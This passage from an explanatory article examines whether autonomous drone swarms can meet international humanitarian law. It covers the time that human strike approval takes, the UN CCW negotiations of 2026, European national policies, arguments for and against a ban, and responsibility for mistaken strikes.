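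Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. An operator cannot call off a swarm that is keeping radio silence. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while some drones fly for hours. But a swarm can also help verify targets, because a second drone can view the target from another angle and the drones can wait before attacking without putting a crew at risk.

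**Review of new weapons.** Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates in Geneva that Article 36 of the same protocol legally requires states to review new weapons. A state must determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Germany, France and Britain, but not the United States or Turkey.

Reviewers first have to decide what counts as the weapon. An army with five types of drone on common software can combine them in 31 ways, without counting how many of each type fly, and every update may change how they behave together. Reviewers who examine each aircraft separately will miss faults that arise only when the aircraft operate together.

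### The time it takes to approve a strike

If a person needs 20 seconds to approve each target, and each drone has its own target, the time adds up quickly:

| Drones | Time for one person | People needed to finish in six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 500 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 28 |
| 10,000 | About 56 hours | 556 |

The figure of 56 hours is for one person approving strikes by 10,000 drones. At 18 drones per operator, the ratio in the Vesti report, an army would have 556 operators, who could approve every strike in six minutes. Individual approval becomes impractical when an army wants far fewer operators.

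In six minutes, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres, so the drones have to keep watching targets that the operator has already approved. They also have to wait for one another. If each attacked as soon as it had permission, one would arrive every 20 seconds, and a launcher that needs 12 seconds per engagement could fire at them all in turn.

Approving targets in groups saves time only if the person does not check each one. Twenty seconds for a group of 18 vehicles leaves about one second for each. If the software is wrong about one object in 50, there is a 30 percent chance that the group contains at least one mistake. Group approval is easier to defend when the grouping itself is good evidence that the objects are military, as with a column of tanks on a road closed to civilians.

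A UN expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A later version refers to a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic, unofficial UN transcript, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026 that this means a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

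The operator in Wales was therefore approving a specific group only if they had identified that particular column. The chair added that a system's capabilities are what matter. A swarm that can choose its own targets might therefore count as autonomous even when an operator approves every strike.

Scaleout tested **approving areas** with one drone, and Kupriienko of Swarmer expects the same method to be used for groups of ten. If 10,000 drones were spread over 100 areas, a person would need to give only 100 approvals. But on the ICRC's reading, the person would have to foresee every possible strike in an area, so 20 seconds per approval would be far too short. If a proper assessment took an hour, the 100 areas would need 100 hours of work, more than approving all 10,000 targets individually at 20 seconds each. However, staff could do this work before the battle.

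The remaining option is to let the swarm attack whatever it classifies as hostile, without individual approval or narrow limits. A commander who did this probably could not satisfy the rules on distinction and precautions, except perhaps where no civilians are present.

### German, French and British policy

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition software for military drones and to a police force, it has to comply with the Act only for the police use.

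National policies fill part of the gap. In 2021 Germany's governing coalition rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. In 2022 Germany, France and several other European countries jointly proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

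In 2021, France's defence ethics committee took a similar position, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set the limits and the machine cannot change them. The senators who reported on drones in July 2026 want looser rules.

Britain's policy is the most explicit about how swarms are likely to operate. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance.

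All three countries therefore rule out a weapon with no human control at all, which none of the European companies is offering. A drone like Scaleout's, which chose its target within limits people had set, would probably pass the British test and might pass the others. The policies do not specify how large the area may be, how long the permission may last or whether people may be targets.

### The decision in Geneva

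International talks have focused on the same questions. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), on 4 September the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

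Supporters of the agreement made substantial concessions to reach it. The July draft, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses, included human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and variable conditions. It no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had, and did not ban weapons that target people. Austria complained that a few delegations then forced further deletions at the last minute. Turkey accepted the result on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control.

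Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to follow these elements with a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiation in both 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules when the review conference met in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

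CCW decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, describes the last night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text proposed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

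ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments have until 2028 to finish the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the result will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

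Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The outcome obliges governments to work on a text instead of just discussing the subject. But Thales wants to sell SwarmMaster from 2027, and Germany's brigade in Lithuania is due to receive the HX-2 in the same year. European armies may have their first swarms before governments agree on a text, and either Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming binding.

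### For and against a ban

Most proposals for a "ban" would outlaw only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others under limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, with a person able to intervene. These rules could allow a predictable drone that searched an empty training area for tanks, but would prohibit a swarm that looked for soldiers in a zone and attacked them without a person choosing the target. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also supports combining prohibitions with regulations.

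Supporters of a ban make the legal argument that users who do not know what a weapon will strike, or when, cannot easily ensure that the strike is lawful. The ICRC (2026) adds the ethical argument that such weapons effectively delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. More accurate software would weaken the legal argument but not the ethical one. The ICRC also cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that early action works, because governments agreed to it before armies had used the lasers widely.

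The comparison has limits, because an inspector can recognise a laser, whereas the ability to choose targets may be a setting in a drone's software. Auterion can update drones inside closed launch tubes, so an inspection would prove little about what the same drones could do later the same day. A treaty would therefore have to rely heavily on mission records and on each state's own reviews. Bans can also lose support when countries feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia.

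Governments that prefer regulated use, or no new rules, argue that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The second argument has some merit, since a drone can wait for a better view when a frightened soldier might shoot. However, none of the European companies has published how often its software selects the wrong object in combat, so nobody can compare it with human operators. Austria disputes that existing law is sufficient, arguing that without common rules each country will interpret it differently. Turkey's reservations in September suggest that this is already happening.

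The main military arguments for autonomy concern jamming and speed. A swarm that needs human approval to attack cannot do so if jamming blocks the request, and people may be too slow to direct hundreds of drones. French senators and American officials have both described similar problems.

Even under jamming, a human can sometimes choose the target, either by approving a fixed target before launch or by marking one before the final approach, as in Maryland. This is harder when a drone first finds a mobile target in a jammed area. Requiring individual approval in such cases means giving up some strikes that would have been lawful and useful, and advocates of human control should openly accept that loss.

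Speed is a good reason to make defensive weapons autonomous. Ships have long carried guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically while a sailor supervises, and those missiles have nobody inside. Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in attack, where a 20-second approval adds little to a long flight and an army can assign more people if many targets need approval.

On the published evidence, the case for binding limits is strongest where people are the targets. Software has the most difficulty judging people's legal status, and a ban on letting software target people directly would have little effect on the European companies, because their published strike tests have mainly used vehicles. The ban would restrict future uses in Ukraine, where swarms already attack soldiers. But attacks could continue under the procedure Kupriienko described in 2025, in which a commander approved the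 specific target.

### Responsibility when a swarm makes a mistake

Suppose a scout drone mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier and passes its position to a drone from another manufacturer, which destroys the bus. The commander who approved the area, the operator who started the mission and the legal experts who reviewed the software two updates earlier all contributed to the attack, but none of them chose the bus as a target.

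Drones cannot bear responsibility, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed a sentence to that effect in the UN draft. However, the group argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. Under existing law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. But an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not be a violation, so the victims' families could have no legal claim even if the facts were undisputed.

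Criminal responsibility is narrower because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who relied on tested software would usually have neither. A commander who kept using the swarm after reports of similar mistakes would have a much weaker defence. The manufacturer may owe the army repairs or money under its contract, but that does not necessarily help the victims.

Swarms also make mistaken strikes harder to investigate. A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes, and the decisive mistake may have happened on another drone, which in a coalition may belong to another country. An army could name one person in advance as responsible for each area and record which software version each drone carried. It could also require each drone to send its last image and classification to another drone in the swarm before impact. A 100-kilobyte image would take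 0.4 seconds to send over a link of 2 megabits per second.
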